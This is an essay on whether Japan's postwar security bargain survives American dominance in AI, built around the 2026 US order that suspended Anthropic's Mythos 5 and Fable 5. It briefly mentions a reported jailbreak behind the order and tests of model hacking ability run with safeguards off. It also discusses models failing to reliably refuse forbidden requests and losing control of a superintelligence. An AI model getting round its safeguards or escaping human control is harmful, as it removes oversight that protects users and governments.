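In April 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 organisations. Japan's government also wanted access. Finance Minister Katayama Satsuki said that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who visited Japan until 13 May, had promised it within two weeks (The Straits Times, *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*). On 22 May, while Japan waited, its Financial Services Agency urged banks to prepare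 for AI-assisted attacks and to consider suspending their systems if necessary.

Japan received access to Mythos on 2 June, about six days late. Anthropic added some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that day, including Japan's government and several of its financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Katayama said Japan was "very grateful". Japan Today reported that major Japanese banks had also just received GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar model from OpenAI. Japan thus had two suppliers, both subject to American export law.

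Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*).

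The Commerce Department's letter gave no detailed reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and it called the problem narrow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Earlier American controls had covered chips and, briefly, the files that contain a model, but not the use of a model already running in an American data centre.

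On 26 June the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

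| Model | Who had it in Japan | On 12 June | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, unveiled in April | The government and several financial institutions, from 2 June | Not named in the order | Apparently never withdrawn |
| Mythos 5 | Unclear | Disabled for everyone | Some trusted partners from 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic's ordinary customers | Disabled for everyone | 1 July |

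The April model, which Japan had just received, should have kept working, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that access to all its other models would continue. Many headlines suggested otherwise by saying simply "Mythos". It is unclear whether Japan's government and banks had already moved to Mythos 5, or whether any of them were among the trusted partners. Japanese customers clearly did lose access to Fable 5, for just under three weeks.

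This did little obvious harm to Japan's defences. Other strong models stayed available, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. The episode matters more as a precedent, because the order at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

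### Five conditions of the original bargain

Yoshida's bargain worked under five conditions that may not hold if the protector leads in AI. This is an inference from the history, not a finding of research on AI.

**The United States needed Japan's bases and industry.** It still needs the bases as long as it has to deter China at close range. It depends less on Japanese industry in general than it did in 1950, but more on a few products. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers, chemicals and machines that chip factories use, and no country has the whole supply chain for advanced AI chips at home, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). A decisive advantage in AI would weaken both needs. If the United States could disable Chinese forces from a distance, it would have less use for the naval base at Yokosuka, and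 automated laboratories and factories might eventually replace Japanese suppliers.

**Security and wealth were largely separate.** American soldiers defended Japan but did not run its factories, and a quarrel over troop numbers did not stop production at Toyota. An AI model, however, can both protect a bank's software and write it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when a state loses access, its companies become easier to attack and also fall behind foreign competitors. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Japan could hardly leave this part of its defence to the United States and still keep full control of its economic growth.

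**The United States opened its market and licensed its technology.** When a Japanese company bought a licence in the 1950s, its engineers learned the process and kept that knowledge regardless of any later order from Washington. A company that subscribes to an AI model gets only the model's output, while the supplier keeps the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. COCOM's Cold War controls restricted exports of machines and blueprints, whereas the order of June 2026 restricted a continuing service, which a government can stop after the customer has come to depend on it. American companies want to sell to Japan, so this condition holds in ordinary times, but only with their government's permission.

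**Japan could threaten to drift away or collapse.** American officials accepted a small Japanese army partly because they feared that pressing for a larger one would turn voters towards neutrality. An essay by the research organisation Forethought advises today's allies to make a similar threat, by being willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them its best AI models. This threat would be hard to believe from Japan, because China accuses it of remilitarising and Japanese leaders see no alternative to the American treaty. China could also withhold its own best models.

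*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests a less drastic source of influence. If the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically able countries could mediate and certify what each side has. Japan has the skills, but it hosts so many American troops that China might not trust its certification.

The danger of collapse is more useful to Japan. A successful attack on Japan's largest banks could spread to American markets, which may be why the promise of Mythos came from the Treasury secretary. But if the United States no longer feared China, it would have less reason to worry about losing Japan to it.

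**The United States could not withdraw its protection in a day.** Either country must give a year's notice to leave the 1960 treaty, and moving tens of thousands of troops takes time. Even during the Nixon shocks, the United States kept its bases and nuclear guarantee in place. The order of June 2026, by contrast, took effect within hours. The comparison is limited, because the order covered only two commercial products and did not affect the treaty. But as Japan's defence comes to depend more on such products, a single letter could suspend more of it. This condition already no longer holds for AI services, even though the United States does not have a decisive lead in AI.

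### The case that the bargain holds

Nobody knows whether the United States or China will be first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Given that uncertainty, Forethought advises US allies to ask for continued access to the best models in return for chips, diplomatic support and military help. Its essay names Japan among the countries with influence over AI but does not estimate how much a Japanese refusal to help would slow the United States down.

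American companies also have reasons to keep foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. Some American policy researchers want the government to encourage this trade. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* introduces a report he wrote with three colleagues on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies.

Japan may not need to own AI models to profit from them. Forethought argues that AI creates wealth only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies sell similar products, competition should keep prices down and leave much of the gain to their customers. This would suit Japan, which grew rich after the war partly by using technology invented elsewhere. The argument is weaker if one company gets far ahead of the others, or if robots eventually replace the workers.

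Siding with a superpower can also bring good terms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends this as one of four approaches, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and spreading the risk among suppliers. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in the American network of data centres. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Yoshida had accepted a similar limit when he promised Dulles not to make a treaty with Beijing.

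On this view, the order of June 2026 was a clumsy first attempt at control that the government soon corrected. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse such powers. They point to another executive order from June 2026, which set up a permanent process for reviewing frontier models before release. They are probably right that the United States will restrict models again, but it has a strong reason to do so more carefully, since its first order cut off American customers too.

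### The case that it fails

The opposing case is much stronger if the American lead becomes decisive. Forethought imagines a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output. Japan would then have almost nothing to offer that its protector could not get at home. Sugita argues that Yoshida's policy worked because Washington had reasons to accept it. If so, a similar policy would last only as long as the protector had such reasons.

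*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the choice of a middle power that cannot compete in the AI race to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a hugely destructive war with its rivals. Even then, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

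A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risks add up. Suppose each of the three conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, and there is also a 70 per cent chance that the winner respects its ally's sovereignty:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The wager would then succeed about one time in four. But Japan would face most of these dangers without the alliance too. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, Japan would be in danger even if it had closed the bases at Yokosuka and Kadena. It is therefore more useful to compare Japan's chances as an ally with its chances alone, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* offers little hope for a middle power on its own either.

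The alliance adds the danger of entrapment. A country that expected to lose the AI race permanently might attack the leader first, and American bases in Japan would be obvious targets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive war. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Japan could suffer heavily in one, even though it did not control the technology that caused it.

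The forecast behind the Vassal's Wager holds only if access to AI decides nearly everything else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges that events would be much harder to predict if progress levelled off before AI could automate its own research. In that case, Japan's bases, factories and money would keep more of their value. The argument that the bargain would fail is therefore convincing for a decisive American advantage in AI, but not for every American lead.

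### Hedges against losing access

A third position is that the bargain can hold if Japan prepares for interruptions. Woodward and Rogoyski do not think it realistic for any country except the United States and China to train models that keep up with the best. One cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The hardware and energy cost of training a leading model has also risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They recommend several cheaper layers of protection instead:

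- Agreements with the producing country that set out published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and compensation.
- Computing centres at home that can run models for the government and essential services, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Locally stored copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
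- Computing facilities shared with other countries.
- People who can test, adapt and run the models, together with basic security measures such as prompt software updates.

Japan's experience since 1960 shows how vague wording and secret exceptions can weaken an agreement on prior consultation. A promise about AI would be stronger if it named the models covered, set a notice period and let existing users keep using them until that period ended. Washington would probably want an exception for emergencies, and it presented the June 2026 order as a matter of national security.

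Open-weight models are a more dependable fallback, because nobody can take back a stored copy, but they are less capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model yet. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results of British and American government tests comparing its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, whose weights their makers keep private.

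| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run code of its choice | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' usual safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do. The gap matters a lot to a country under attack by someone with a better model, but less for routine defensive work such as sorting alerts and checking code.

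Older AI capabilities also become cheap quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would cut it to about an eighth after two years. Japan could therefore afford to match what the leaders had some time ago, though they would have advanced further by then.

Politics may limit this fallback too. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on them in July 2026. A Japanese ministry that relied on Kimi K3 would probably face objections at home and from the Americans. Running Kimi K3 also takes expensive hardware, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together.

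Japan has chosen what Woodward and Rogoyski call "selective fallback". It pays for some domestic models and computing power but remains part of global supply chains. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment in national AI programmes. This figure may overstate the share of countries that publish their plans. It also doesn't measure independence, since about 70 per cent of the projects the think tank tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

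The government reportedly plans to count some AI spending towards a security spending target of 3 per cent of GDP, which could help pay for a fallback. The plan would also let Tokyo show Washington a larger defence effort while buying something with civilian uses. But reclassifying projects that Japan would have funded anyway would add nothing to its security.

Brookings, another Washington think tank, recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for industry, transport, health care and critical infrastructure. American platforms are less entrenched in these fields, and customers care more about safety and control than price. The advice suits Japan's manufacturers, although Brookings warns that China is already formidable in robotics.

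Forethought also suggests hosting American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access, but this would help Japan less than it appears to. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through other companies' cloud services also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic itself. A data centre in Osaka would not have preserved Japan's access unless the US government had also agreed to keep it running.

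Another suggestion is for Japan to invest in leading AI companies on condition that they guarantee it access. The investments Japan promised in the 2025 trade deal would not secure access by themselves, because the American president chooses the projects. Japan would have to negotiate access separately.

### Binding the leader in advance

Hedges would help Japan through an interruption, but they could not restrain a country with a decisive advantage. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways the leader could limit itself beforehand.

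Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Forethought goes further and proposes a superintelligence that would refuse to help any government crush a middle power. Under this proposal, the United States could grow much richer than its allies but could not use the system to conquer or coerce them.

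Such a promise would be hard to keep and even harder to verify. Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests. Other countries would need proof that the known models followed the rule and that no secret model existed without it. A model that obeyed the rule might still help build a successor that did not, or invent a technology that the army could use without AI. Forethought adds that to make the promise permanent, people would have to give up their power to retrain the system or shut it down. The United States is unlikely to agree to that, and if it did, a mistake in the rules could be impossible to correct.

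Even a perfect rule of this kind would not fully solve Japan's problem, because Japan would also need a right of access to AI. The order of June 2026 did not violate Japan's sovereignty in the usual sense, since a country may refuse to sell its products. Forethought suggests training superintelligence to ensure that other countries get equal access to the best AI, but this would raise the same problems of control and verification.

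Patell and Guest explain why ordinary promises might fail too. A leading state's intentions can change once it has overwhelming power, and what it loses by breaking its word can become trivial. Suppose the United States would lose 2 per cent of its national output by breaking a promise. If AI made its economy ten times as large, the same loss would be only 0.2 per cent. Even expensive bases abroad would then be weak evidence of good intentions, because a government that planned to exploit its advantage later could also afford to maintain them. During the Cold War, by contrast, American bases reassured Japan partly because the United States needed them for its own purposes.

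Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing and enforce agreed rules. A leading country could then place a model on its ally's chips. The ally could use the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. This would meet Japan's need more directly than a promise of restraint.

It would also prevent the United States from withdrawing models because of a suspected flaw in their safeguards, as it did in June 2026. Washington might therefore agree to share older models irrevocably but not the newest ones. The guarantee would cover only the model already delivered, so the two countries would have to negotiate again over its successor. The chips would need supervised factories, protection against tampering and a design that every country trusted. Patell and Guest cite an estimate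 that the technology could take several years to develop.

The United States could also keep AI chips abroad as security for a promise. It could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Japan would be a poor host because the arrangement requires a place over which the United States has little control, and American forces are already stationed throughout Japan. A Japanese government that depended on those forces for its defence would also find it very hard to seize or destroy the chips.

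All these schemes depend on timing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will win. It compares a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources with a 20 per cent chance of everything. The two are equal on average, but a cautious government should prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth would be worth much more to it than the last. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to share.

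Japan's position differs because it is not competing to lead in AI and could only offer help to a country that is. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that lets the leader pull ahead in exchange for limited promises may later be too weak to demand better ones. Despite Japan's different position, this reasoning suggests that it should ask for commitments early. At the end of 2026, the United States wants Japan to pay more for American troops, spend more on its own forces and invest in American industry. Japan could ask for written guarantees of access to AI in return, and it will have less to offer for them if the American lead becomes decisive.
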